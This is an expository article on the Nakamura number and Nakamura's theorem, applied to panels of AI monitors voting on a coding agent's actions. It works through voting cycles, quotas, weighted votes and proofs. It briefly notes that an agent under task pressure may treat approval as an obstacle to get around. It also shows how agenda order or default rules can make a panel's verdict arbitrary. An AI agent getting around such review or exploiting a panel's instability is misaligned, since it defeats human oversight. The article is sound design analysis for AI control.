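# The Nakamura number and whether a panel of AI monitors can always reach a stable verdict

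## Voting panels, cycles and the core

The Nakamura number is a whole number assigned to a voting rule. If a group chooses among fewer options than this number, the rule leaves at least one option that no other option defeats, whatever the voters prefer. If there are as many options or more, some pattern of preferences makes every option lose to another. Kenjiro Nakamura, a Japanese game theorist, proved this in 1979. His theorem applies to committees of any sort, including the committees of AI models that researchers have recently begun to propose for reviewing what another AI system is about to do.

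Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, asks to run a script that copies a company's customer records to a new database and then deletes the old ones. A panel of three monitors reviews the request before anything runs. A monitor is an AI model that reviews another system's action and votes on what to do about it. The panel has three possible verdicts. Release runs the script as written, edit removes the deletion and runs the rest, and halt stops the job.

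The monitors have different instructions. Monitor 1 checks whether the agent gets its task done, so it ranks release first, edit second (the copying at least happens) and halt last. Monitor 2 looks for irreversible damage, so it ranks edit first and halt second, since neither deletes anything, and release last. Monitor 3 checks that the company's systems stay consistent. The request has come in the middle of a business day, so its first choice is to halt and wait for the night. If the job must run now, it prefers release to edit, because engineers have tested the original script, while the edited version is untested and leaves two sets of records to drift apart.

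| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | release | edit | halt |
| Second choice | edit | halt | release |
| Third choice | halt | release | edit |

The panel decides by majority, so two votes carry a motion. The members compare the verdicts in pairs:

| Vote | In favour of the winner | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| release or edit | monitors 1 and 3 | monitor 2 | release, 2 to 1 |
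| edit or halt | monitors 1 and 2 | monitor 3 | edit, 2 to 1 |
| halt or release | monitors 2 and 3 | monitor 1 | halt, 2 to 1 |

Release defeats edit, edit defeats halt, and halt defeats release. Whatever the panel picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Each monitor ranks the options consistently, but combining their votes produces a cycle. This pattern is called Condorcet's paradox. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) illustrates it with these same three rankings, using letters for the options.

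### Why people propose panels of AI monitors

Two widely used coding tools already have an automated reviewer, but each has only one. In OpenAI's Codex, a separate agent approves or denies any action that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it may work freely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that the two roles are separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle to get around. The case for automating the review is that people do it badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the tool approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier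 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The usual argument for having several monitors is that they fail in different ways. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose that a set of independent evaluators approve an agent's high-stakes actions. For example, a policy evaluator may correctly apply the written rule to an outdated picture of the network, while a dependency checker has current network data but no information about business risk. They therefore propose combining evaluators for policy, system state, risk and simulated effects, with human-supervised ones for exceptional cases. This is sensible, but a mix of this kind, such as the three monitors above, also brings conflicting priorities, which can produce a cycle.

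Another worry is that a reviewer might itself go wrong. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, define k-oversight as the property that, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents each had a strategy at some point that would have prevented it. Two-oversight therefore protects against a single rogue agent. Their theory is about which agents could have prevented the harm and doesn't involve preferences.

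The idea of a reviewing committee is older than these designs. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, an essay from the time when AutoGPT was the best-known language-model agent, proposes that an agent have fresh copies of a language model criticise each of its plans, and compares this to bringing a new person into a committee to review its work. A harmful plan would have to get past several instances of the model, and the agent would ask a human whenever the predicted consequences were too severe and too likely. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind proposes something similar at the scale of institutions. In a talk announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Closing the Democratic Loop* (2026), he argues for oversight systems that read the logs of AI agents, test them against specific commitments, issue signed verdicts, and escalate serious violations to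 humans, regulators or the public.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, report that organisations increasingly use panels that vote yes or no to verify facts, review code and screen decisions. They analyse 174,384 approve-or-reject votes by 28 language models. A panel choosing between two verdicts, such as release and halt, cannot cycle under majority rule. A cycle would require one majority to rank release above halt and another to rank halt above release. Any two majorities share at least one member, and no member can rank each verdict above the other.

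A cycle needs at least three possible verdicts, and newer designs allow them. For example, He and Yu's panel can approve, reject or escalate. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) let a single AI reviewer retain a proposal, replace it or escalate. Given the same 48 correct proposals, Qwen3-8B retained all of them and Mistral-Small-24B replaced all of them. The models were small, the tasks were synthetic, and a single reviewer cannot form a voting cycle. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that monitors with the same options and information will favor the same verdict.

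### The rule, the profile and the core

Ali's study also shows why it helps to describe a voting rule separately from the opinions that go into it. In its main experiment, he kept the reviews fixed and changed only the rule for when they became binding. When any recommendation took effect, each model turned 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones. All 96 were kept when a replacement required checkable evidence that the proposal broke a constraint.

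A panel's voting rule, taken alone, is a *simple game*: a list of the *winning coalitions*. These are the sets of monitors with enough members or voting weight to change the verdict when all their members want the change. The three-monitor majority panel has four winning coalitions: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. A single monitor is a losing coalition. The list doesn't depend on the case being judged or the number of possible verdicts.

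A *profile* is a list of every monitor's preferences over the verdicts, such as the table of rankings above. Saying that a monitor prefers one verdict to another means only that it ranks that verdict higher, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, describe how a simple game and a profile together determine which verdicts beat which. Verdict x *beats* verdict y if every member of some winning coalition prefers x to y. In the worked case, release beats edit because monitors 1 and 3 both rank it higher and {1, 3} is a winning coalition. Edit does not beat release because only monitor 2 prefers it and {2} is not a winning coalition.

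The *core* is the set of verdicts that no other verdict beats, and a verdict in the core is *stable*. In the worked case the core is empty. A stable verdict can still be wrong. If all three monitors misread the script and ranked release first, release would be stable, and the old records would be lost.

A *cycle* is a chain of verdicts in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. Halt, edit, release is a cycle because edit beats halt, release beats edit, and halt beats release. If the core is empty and the number of verdicts is finite, there must be a cycle. An empty core means that every verdict is beaten by another, so we can start at any verdict and keep moving to one that beats it. Because there are finitely many verdicts, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, and the verdicts from that first visit until the return form a cycle.

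A cycle does not always leave the core empty. Suppose the panel gains a fourth verdict, "escalate to a human", and all three monitors rank it first while keeping the rest of their rankings. The original three verdicts still form a cycle, but escalate beats each of them by three votes to none and nothing beats escalate, so it is the only verdict in the core. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, state that the "beats" relation is free of cycles if and only if every finite subset of the options has a nonempty core. In this example, the core is empty when the options are only the original three verdicts.

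Always offering escalation gives a panel a stable verdict only if the monitors rank escalation high enough. In Ali's test with the three-way choice, neither model escalated in 288 reviews. The models may have had no reason to, because his instructions reserved escalation for comparisons the reviewer could not verify, and the task data contained what the reviewer needed. Even so, a verdict that monitors hardly ever favour will not resolve a cycle among the others.

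A *vetoer* is a monitor, or a human, who belongs to every winning coalition. The majority panel has none, because any two monitors can win without the third. If the rule also requires monitor 3's agreement, the winning coalitions are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Release still beats edit and halt still beats release, but edit no longer beats halt, because only monitors 1 and 2 prefer edit and they can't win without monitor 3. Halt, which is monitor 3's first choice, is now stable. A vetoer's first choice is always stable, because no coalition can win without the vetoer, and the vetoer won't join a move away from the verdict it likes best.

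### Getting an output and getting a stable one

Designers can always make a panel with an empty core produce an output by adding a default for votes that don't settle the matter. He and Yu's rule, for example, rejects an action if there is a veto or enough rejections, approves it if there is a quorum of approvals, and escalates it in all other cases. Escalation is only a default in this rule, and the evaluators never vote for it.

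Nakamura's theorem addresses whether a verdict would survive a challenge by a winning coalition, which is a separate question from whether a procedure produces a verdict. Suppose the three monitors vote between two verdicts, and the winner then faces the third. If release meets edit first, release wins and then loses to halt. If edit meets halt first, edit wins and then loses to release. If halt meets release first, halt wins and then loses to edit. The procedure always ends after two votes, and the verdict that sits out the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore in effect chooses the verdict, and the same monitors with the same rankings would reach a different one if the software chose a different first pair.

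A fixed default doesn't make the verdict stable either. If the panel halts whenever it finds a cycle, monitors 1 and 2, who both prefer edit, can impose it under the panel's own rule. How much this matters depends on whether the verdict can be reopened. If the panel votes once and nobody may reopen the question, an unstable verdict is as final as a stable one, though it is arbitrary. If monitors can move amendments, or the agent can resubmit its request, a majority can always overturn the verdict.

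### Arrow's question and Nakamura's

Most readers who know about voting paradoxes will have learned of them through Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which requires more of a voting rule than Nakamura's does. Arrow wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. As Livson and Prokopenko set it out, with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can accept every profile, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options solely by how the voters rank those two, avoid a dictator, and always produce a transitive ranking, one in which x ranks at least as high as z whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z. Nakamura required only one option that nothing beats. To see the difference, suppose the three monitors must be unanimous to change a verdict, monitors 1 and 2 keep their earlier rankings, and monitor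 3 adopts monitor 1's. All three now prefer edit to halt, so edit beats halt, but they split over release and edit, and over release and halt. The resulting group ranking isn't transitive, because release ties with both edit and halt even though edit ranks above halt. The panel can still reach a stable verdict, since nothing beats release or edit. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) observes that most multi-agent language-model systems settle on an answer by majority vote, a judge or consensus, and it takes Arrow's theorem to imply that no optimal way of deciding exists. That conclusion is too hasty for a system that needs only one answer and not a full ranking.

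Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson found a condition in 1961 that guarantees a nonempty core under majority vote. In *The core of a simple game with ordinal preferences*, Nakamura (1975) used a simpler proof to show that the same condition is enough under every proper rule, meaning a rule under which any two winning coalitions share a member. Nakamura's 1979 theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee for every profile.

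Published work on AI panels does not appear to have used the Nakamura number, so applying it to them is an inference from the theorem. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) comes closest. It defines a "cover number" that amounts to the same count, but for sets of monitors that may err together rather than for monitors with different preferences.

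## The Nakamura number and how to calculate it

The *Nakamura number* of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. If the rule has a vetoer, who belongs to every winning coalition, no such collection exists and the number is infinite by convention. The number depends only on which coalitions are winning, so a designer can calculate it before the panel sees any cases.

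The Nakamura number of the three-monitor majority panel is 3. Any two of the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share a monitor, but no monitor belongs to all three coalitions. These same coalitions won the three votes in the customer records case.

Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, assume that the full panel wins, the empty coalition loses, and a winning coalition that gains a member still wins. These assumptions hold for any sensible panel. The last one lets us look only at *minimal* winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves, because shrinking the coalitions in a collection can't give them a new common member. A five-monitor majority panel has sixteen winning coalitions, but we need to check only the ten with exactly three members. Its Nakamura number is also 3, because any two groups of three out of five must overlap, but {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and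 {1, 2, 4} have no common member.

### Counting the outvoted monitors

The Nakamura number is usually easier to calculate by looking at the monitors outside each winning coalition, which are the ones it can outvote. Several winning coalitions have no common member exactly when every monitor is outside at least one of them, so the sets of outvoted monitors together cover the panel. The Nakamura number is therefore the smallest number of sets of outvoted monitors needed to cover the panel. In the three-monitor panel, a majority can outvote at most one monitor, so covering the panel takes three sets.

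This gives a formula for any panel with equal votes. Suppose there are n monitors and q votes carry a motion. A winning coalition has at least q members, so it outvotes at most n − q. With k coalitions, the outvoted sets cover at most k(n − q) monitors, and covering all n therefore requires k to be at least n/(n − q). That many coalitions, rounded up to a whole number, are also enough. We can divide the panel into groups of n − q monitors, with a smaller last group if the division isn't exact. The monitors outside any one group number at least q, so they form a winning coalition that outvotes the group. Hence

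Nakamura number = n/(n − q), rounded up.

If q = n, every monitor has a veto, so the Nakamura number is infinite. Freixas and Kurz trace the formula to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974) and to later work by Bezalel Peleg and by Nakamura.

The table applies the formula to five panel sizes. The last column is the Nakamura number minus one, which is the largest number of possible verdicts for which the rule guarantees a stable verdict.

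| Monitors (n) | Quota (q) | Most monitors outvoted at once | Nakamura number | Largest safe number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | infinite | no limit |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | infinite | no limit |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite | no limit |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | infinite | no limit |
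| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | infinite | no limit |

Raising the quota doesn't always increase the Nakamura number. A nine-monitor panel has a Nakamura number of 3 whether it requires five votes or six, a two-thirds majority. A winning coalition can leave out four monitors under the first quota and three under the second, and in both cases it takes three of these left-out groups to cover the whole panel. Raising the quota to seven increases the number to 5.

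Adding monitors under majority rule doesn't help either. In an odd panel of 2k + 1 monitors, a majority can outvote k of them. Two outvoted groups can cover all but one monitor, and a third can cover that one, so the number is 3 for every odd panel of three or more. In an even panel of 2k, a majority needs k + 1 votes and can outvote only k − 1 monitors. Two outvoted groups then leave at least two monitors uncovered. A third group can cover both if the panel has six or more monitors, so the number is again 3. With four monitors, a majority can outvote only one, so covering the panel takes four groups and the number is 4. With two monitors, majority rule is the same as unanimity. The result for four monitors depends on ties counting as losses. If two votes out of four were enough to change the verdict, the number would be 2.

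A designer who starts from a list of m verdicts can use the formula in reverse to find the quota q. The Nakamura number exceeds m exactly when q is greater than n(m − 1)/m. For the four verdicts release, edit, escalate and halt, the quota must be more than three-quarters of the panel. A panel of five needs four votes, a panel of seven needs six, and a panel of nine needs seven. A panel of four would have to be unanimous.

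If no monitor is a vetoer, the Nakamura number is at most n, the number of monitors. This is because for each monitor, the rest of the panel can win without it, and these n coalitions have no common member. Freixas and Kurz show that the only rule that reaches this maximum gives monitors equal votes and sets a quota of n − 1. A panel without a vetoer therefore needs at least one more monitor than it has possible verdicts to guarantee a stable verdict.

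*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* notes that, without a vetoer, the Nakamura number is also at most the size of the smallest winning coalition plus one. The bound holds because we can list that coalition and, for each of its members, the full panel without that member. All of these coalitions win, and nobody belongs to all of them.

This ceiling matters when a panel has a fast track. Suppose five monitors normally need four votes, which gives a Nakamura number of 5, and someone adds a provision that monitors 1 and 2 can change the verdict by themselves. The smallest winning coalition now has two members, so the number can be at most 3. It is exactly 3 because the new coalition leaves out monitors 3, 4 and 5, and it takes two more coalitions to leave out 1 and 2, one at a time. The rule is now safe for only two verdicts, down from four. Freixas and Kurz show more generally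 that adding ways to win can lower the number or leave it unchanged, and adding requirements can raise it or leave it unchanged.

### Weighted votes

Some panels might give more weight to a stronger model or to a human. Let W be the total weight and q the quota. A winning coalition has weight at least q, so the monitors it outvotes have a combined weight of at most W − q. The Nakamura number is therefore the fewest bins of capacity W − q that can hold the whole panel, where each monitor's size is its weight. Each monitor needs to be packed only once, because if it appears in more than one outvoted set, we can remove it from all but one without causing any coalition to lose. Freixas and Kurz connect this to the cutting-stock problem, in which a factory cuts ordered lengths from as few standard rods as possible.

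For example, five monitors, A to E, might have weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 9. With a quota of 6, each bin has capacity 3. A fills one bin, B and D fill another, and C and E fill a third. Two bins would hold only 6, so the Nakamura number is 3. Removing each bin's monitors in turn leaves the winning coalitions {B, C, D, E}, {A, C, E} and {A, B, D}, each with weight 6.

With a quota of 7, the capacity falls to 2 and A no longer fits in any bin. The other four monitors have a total weight of 6, so they can't win without A. That makes A a vetoer and the Nakamura number infinite. A designer who looked only at the quota of seven votes out of nine could easily miss this veto.

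Freixas and Kurz prove bounds that don't require any packing. If the weights and the quota are whole numbers and w is the largest weight, then

W/(W − q) ≤ Nakamura number ≤ W/(W − q − w + 1),

with both fractions rounded up. The lower bound follows from the total capacity: k bins hold at most k(W − q). For the upper bound, fill each bin until the next monitor doesn't fit. The wasted space is then at most w − 1, so every bin except possibly the last holds at least W − q − w + 1. When all weights are 1, the two bounds coincide and give the formula for equal votes. If the denominator on the right is zero or negative, there is no upper bound.

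In the five-monitor example with a quota of 6, the lower bound is 9/3 = 3, which is exact. The upper bound of 9 is useless because five monitors without a vetoer can't have a number above 5. The smallest winning coalition has three members, which gives a better upper bound of 4. With a quota of 7, the lower bound is 9/2, rounded up to 5, while the true number is infinite. The bound falls short because it assumes that weight can be divided freely among the bins, but A's weight can't be split.

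Splitting that weight removes the veto. Suppose the designer replaces every monitor with two separately voting monitors of the same weight and doubles the quota to 14 out of 18. The capacity is now 4. Two bins each hold a monitor of weight 3 and one of weight 1, two more each hold a pair of weight 2, and a fifth holds the remaining two monitors of weight 1. The number is therefore 5, which equals the lower bound. Freixas and Kurz prove that the lower bound is always exact with enough copies of each member and the same relative quota.

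The bounds are also close in a large panel where no member has much weight. If the quota is 70% of the total weight and no member has more than 2%, the lower bound is 1/0.30 and the upper bound is at most 1/0.28. Both round up to 4, so the Nakamura number is 4 however the weights are distributed.

For small panels, the lower bound calculated from the weights can be less than the Nakamura number. Suppose a panel has ten members, five of weight 9 and five of weight 7, with a quota of 60 out of 80. The lower bound is 80/20 = 4. But any two members fit into a bin of capacity 20 and no three do, so the panel needs five bins. The rule is equivalent to one with equal votes and a quota of eight out of ten, for which the bound gives the correct answer of 5. Rewriting the weights doesn't always make the bound equal the Nakamura number. Freixas and Kurz give an eleven-member rule whose number is 4 even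 though the bound is below 4 for every possible choice of weights.

A member may also have weight without influence. With weights 2, 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the fourth monitor never changes whether a coalition wins. The rule is therefore majority voting among the other three, and its Nakamura number is 3. Four monitors with equal votes and a quota of 3 have a Nakamura number of 4, so halving one monitor's vote reduces by one the number of possible verdicts the panel can safely choose among.

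### How hard the calculation is

Calculating the Nakamura number is hard, as packing problems generally are. Freixas and Kurz show that for weighted votes, even deciding whether the number is 2 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input.

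The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. It treats the numbers as voting weights and sets the quota to half the total. Each bin then has a capacity of half the total, so two bins can hold all the numbers if and only if the list splits evenly. An algorithm that could tell whether the Nakamura number is 2 would therefore solve the partition problem.

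The problem is hard even when all the winning coalitions are listed in advance. In *Computational complexity in the design of voting rules*, Takamiya and Tanaka (2016) prove that deciding whether the core can be empty, given such a list and a number of verdicts, is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check a proof that the core can be empty, which would be a small enough collection of winning coalitions with no common member. The problem remains NP-complete if every winning coalition leaves out at most three members. It becomes easy if each leaves out at most two, because finding the smallest collection in which every member is left out at least once then amounts to pairing up as many members as possible.

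Takamiya and Tanaka conclude that designers will sometimes be unable to check a voting rule in practice. This is a reasonable worry for a shareholders' meeting with thousands of different holdings, but AI monitor panels of the sizes considered here are small enough to check. A program can find the fewest bins for every subset of the panel, starting with single monitors and using the answers for small subsets to work out those for larger ones. For n monitors this takes roughly 3ⁿ steps, which is fewer than 20,000 for nine monitors and about 14 million for fifteen, and an ordinary computer can easily do either. For larger panels, which often contain many interchangeable members, Freixas and Kurz give a shorter calculation that counts a coalition's members of each kind instead of listing them individually.

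### Proper and strong rules

Two properties of a rule often settle its Nakamura number without any packing. Under a proper rule, any two winning coalitions share a member, so opposite decisions can't both win. A rule is *strong* if, whenever we divide the panel into two sides, at least one side wins, which prevents deadlock. With weighted votes, any quota above half the total weight makes the rule proper, and any quota of at most half makes it strong. Majority voting with an odd number of equal votes is the standard example of a rule with both properties, because exactly one side of any division has more than half the votes.

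**An improper rule has Nakamura number 2.** If a rule is improper, two of its winning coalitions have no common member, so the number is at most 2. It can't be 1, because then the empty coalition would have to win, and it loses. Conversely, a rule with Nakamura number 2 has two winning coalitions with no common member, so it is improper.

Such a rule can fail even with two verdicts. If two votes out of four are enough to change the verdict, monitors 1 and 2 can change it from halt to release, and monitors 3 and 4 can change it back. Freixas and Kurz open their paper with this situation, in which a committee may switch between two versions of a proposal indefinitely.

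**A proper and strong rule without a vetoer has Nakamura number 3.** The number is at least 3 because the rule is proper. To show that three coalitions are enough, Freixas and Kurz take any minimal winning coalition S and remove one member, i. The rest of S loses, so the coalition of i and all the monitors outside S must win, because the rule is strong. This second coalition shares only i with S. Since i isn't a vetoer, some third winning coalition doesn't contain i, and the three coalitions have no common member.

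The five weighted monitors are an example if we lower their quota to 5. The total weight is 9, so in any division exactly one side has at least 5, and the rule is both proper and strong. Let S be {A, B}, with weight 5, and let i be A. The remaining member, B, loses alone, so {A, C, D, E} wins, with weight 7. It shares only A with S. The coalition {B, C, D} wins without A, so the Nakamura number is 3. The same proof works for any weights that avoid ties and vetoes, so changing the weights within those limits can't get a panel past two safe verdicts.

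*The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* works out which numbers are possible for every combination of these properties. Among rules without a vetoer that satisfy the three assumptions above, improper rules have number 2, proper and strong rules have number 3, and rules that are proper but not strong can have any whole number from 3 upward. Only this last group can exceed 3, even among rules under which an additional supporter can turn a win into a loss. The computability condition matters only for infinite sets of voters. Any rule for a finite panel is computable because a finite table can list its winning coalitions (Kumabe and Mihara 2007, *Computability of simple games*).

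The proof that every number from 3 upward is possible divides the panel into k groups and lets a coalition win if it contains every member of at least k − 1 of them. A winning coalition can leave out members of at most one group, so it takes k outvoted sets to cover the panel. With eight monitors in four pairs, a coalition needs three complete pairs and the Nakamura number is 4. But the panel deadlocks if one monitor from each pair votes for a change and the other votes against it, because neither side has a complete pair.

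## Nakamura's theorem and its proof

Take any voting rule under which at least one coalition wins and the empty coalition loses. Nakamura's theorem is then:

*The core is nonempty for every profile of acyclic preferences if and only if the number of verdicts is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.*

Acyclicity is a weak requirement on each monitor's own preferences. A monitor that prefers release to edit and edit to halt can have no preference between release and halt, but it cannot prefer halt to release. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, note that the theorem stays true if every monitor must rank all the verdicts from best to worst, whether or not ties are allowed. When the panel has a vetoer, the Nakamura number is infinite and every finite list of verdicts is safe.

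For panels with equal votes, the condition is older than the theorem and goes back to Ferejohn and Grether (1974). Peleg (1978), in *Consistent Voting Systems*, approached the subject through strategic voting. He constructed rules that treat all voters alike and under which, for every profile, there is a way of voting that gives the same result as honest voting and that no group of voters can gain by abandoning. Packel (1980), in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, remarks that Peleg's inequality is equivalent to his own, which limits m to at most (n − 1)/(n − q), rounded down. This bound is the Nakamura number minus one. When m exceeds this bound, no procedure for choosing verdicts can both return a verdict for every profile and never return one that q monitors all rank below the same alternative.

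Nakamura stated his theorem in terms of winning coalitions instead of vote counts, so it also covers weighted votes, vetoes and fast tracks. His paper, *The vetoers in a simple game with ordinal preferences*, appeared in 1979, the year he died, but Ishikawa and Nakamura's reference list dates it to 1975. His theorem did not include finiteness among the necessary conditions. Kumabe and Mihara added it in 2007, with a proof they describe as more elementary than the original.

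### Why a short list always has a stable verdict

Suppose the number of verdicts m is smaller than the Nakamura number, but some profile leaves the core empty. Four steps lead to a contradiction.

1. Because the list is finite, an empty core implies a cycle. Call its k different verdicts x₁ to xₖ, so that x₂ beats x₁, x₃ beats x₂, and so on, until x₁ beats xₖ. The cycle can't contain more verdicts than the list does, so k is at most m.
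2. Each of the k steps in the cycle has a winning coalition behind it, whose members all prefer the new verdict to the old one. Choose one such coalition for each step.
3. These are at most m coalitions, which is fewer than the Nakamura number. By the definition of that number, they have a common member.
4. That monitor prefers x₂ to x₁, x₃ to x₂, and so on, and it prefers x₁ to xₖ. Its own preferences are therefore cyclic, but the theorem assumes that no monitor's are.

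Suppose a panel of five monitors with a quota of four chooses among the verdicts release, edit, escalate and halt. A cycle has at most four steps, and at most one monitor can fail to support each step, so at least one monitor supports them all. If the cycle followed the order listed, this monitor would have to prefer edit to release, escalate to edit, halt to escalate, and release to halt.

*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* contains a stronger result, which leads to a proof that doesn't use cycles. Suppose that for every verdict, the monitors who prefer some other verdict include a winning coalition. This gives m winning coalitions, one for each verdict. Since m is less than the Nakamura number, at least one monitor belongs to all of them. For every verdict, that monitor prefers some other one. This is impossible if the monitor has a best verdict, which it always does when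 its preferences are acyclic and the list of verdicts is finite. So for at least one verdict, the monitors who prefer another don't include a winning coalition, which makes that verdict stable.

With equal votes and strict rankings, this only requires counting first choices. If five monitors choose among four verdicts, at least two of them must have the same first choice. At most three monitors could then prefer another verdict, and a change needs four. A program could therefore find a stable verdict for this panel from the monitors' first choices alone.

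### Why a longer list can fail

With five verdicts, the five monitors can all have different first choices. This alone doesn't empty the core, but it does when combined with certain rankings of the other four verdicts.

The general construction starts with m verdicts, where m is the Nakamura number, and m winning coalitions L₁ to Lₘ that have no common member. Every monitor is therefore outside at least one of these coalitions, so we can assign each monitor a coalition that it doesn't belong to. We arrange the verdicts in a circle, from x₁ to xₘ and back to x₁. We want each verdict to beat the one before it.

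A monitor assigned to Lₖ ranks the verdict just before xₖ on the circle first, then works backwards around the circle to xₖ, which it ranks last. It therefore prefers every verdict except xₖ to its predecessor. We assigned only monitors outside Lₖ to it, so every member of Lₖ prefers xₖ to its predecessor. Since Lₖ is a winning coalition, xₖ beats its predecessor. This holds all the way round the circle, so each verdict loses to the next one and none is stable.

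To see this with five monitors and a quota of four, return to the script that copies and then deletes customer records. Suppose the panel may release it, edit it, delay it until the night, escalate it to a human, or halt the job for good. The winning coalitions without a common member are the five groups of four. The construction gives these rankings:

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 | Monitor 5 |
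|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | release | edit | delay | escalate | halt |
| Second choice | edit | delay | escalate | halt | release |
| Third choice | delay | escalate | halt | release | edit |
| Fourth choice | escalate | halt | release | edit | delay |
| Fifth choice | halt | release | edit | delay | escalate |

Each monitor's ranking is the previous monitor's with the top verdict moved to the bottom. Five verdicts make ten pairs:

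| Vote | For the verdict named first | For the other | Result with a quota of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| release or edit | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | release beats edit |
| edit or delay | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | edit beats delay |
| delay or escalate | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | delay beats escalate |
| escalate or halt | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | escalate beats halt |
| halt or release | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | halt beats release |
| release or delay | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | neither beats the other |
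| edit or escalate | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 | neither beats the other |
| delay or halt | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | neither beats the other |
| escalate or release | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | neither beats the other |
| halt or edit | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | neither beats the other |

Whatever this panel decides, four of its five members agree on something they would rather have. A different monitor dissents each time.

In a larger panel, more than one monitor can have the same ranking. For example, a panel of nine monitors with a quota of seven also has a Nakamura number of 5. Monitors 1 and 2 get the first ranking in the table, monitors 3 and 4 the second, monitors 5 and 6 the third, monitors 7 and 8 the fourth, and monitor 9 the last. Four of the steps around the circle then pass by seven votes to two, and the other passes by eight to one.

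If the list is longer than the Nakamura number, every monitor can rank the surplus verdicts below all the others, as in Muto's (1984) *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences*. The verdicts on the circle still beat one another in turn, and they all beat the surplus ones, so the core is still empty.

MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, describes the same pattern in terms of vote shares. If voters divide equally among the N rotated rankings of N candidates, each candidate beats the next with a share of 1 − 1/N. This share is two-thirds for three candidates and 90% for ten, and it approaches 100% as N grows. No fixed threshold below 100% therefore rules out cycles for every N.

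### Challenges that come to an end

Besides showing that the core is nonempty, the proof for short lists shows that the "beats" relation has no cycles when the list has fewer verdicts than the Nakamura number, because the proof's last three steps apply to any cycle. As Muto points out, every cycle must include at least as many verdicts as the Nakamura number.

Suppose a panel lets its members reopen a decision, any challenger that beats the current verdict replaces it, and the monitors' rankings stay the same. If the list of m possible verdicts is shorter than the Nakamura number, the panel can never return to a verdict it has left. It therefore changes its verdict at most m − 1 times and, if every possible challenge gets a vote, stops at a stable one. Rubinstein (1980) observes in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* that a system without a stable option might fall into continuous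 cyclic change.

The panel sometimes needs all m − 1 changes. Suppose that the same five monitors, again with a quota of four, choose among release, edit and halt. Monitors 1, 2 and 3 rank them in that order, monitor 4 ranks edit first, halt second and release last, and monitor 5 ranks halt first, release second and edit last. If the panel starts at halt, edit can replace it by four votes to one, and release can then replace edit, also by four to one. Nothing beats release, so the panel stops there. Release could not have replaced halt directly, because only monitors 1, 2 and 3 prefer release to halt, so the panel needs both changes to reach it.

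The order of the challenges can also decide which stable verdict the panel reaches. Suppose three monitors rank release first, halt second and edit last, while two rank halt first, release second and edit last. If the panel starts at edit, either release or halt would win unanimously. If someone proposes halt first, the panel moves to halt and stays there, even though three of the five monitors prefer release. Ties of this kind are hard to avoid. In *Limits of acyclic voting*, Duggan (2016) proves that, under standard conditions, any acyclic rule for three or more options must either make some voter a weak dictator, whose preferences the group can never reverse, or have ties that can survive even if about a third of all voters switch in the same direction.

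The limit of m − 1 changes assumes that each monitor votes by comparing only the two verdicts before it. A monitor that looks ahead might reject a verdict it prefers to the current one because it expects a worse verdict to follow. To account for such foresight, Rubinstein proposed the stability set, a larger set of outcomes than the core. A monitor could also vote for a verdict it likes less in order to reach one it likes more later, and then the limit no longer holds.

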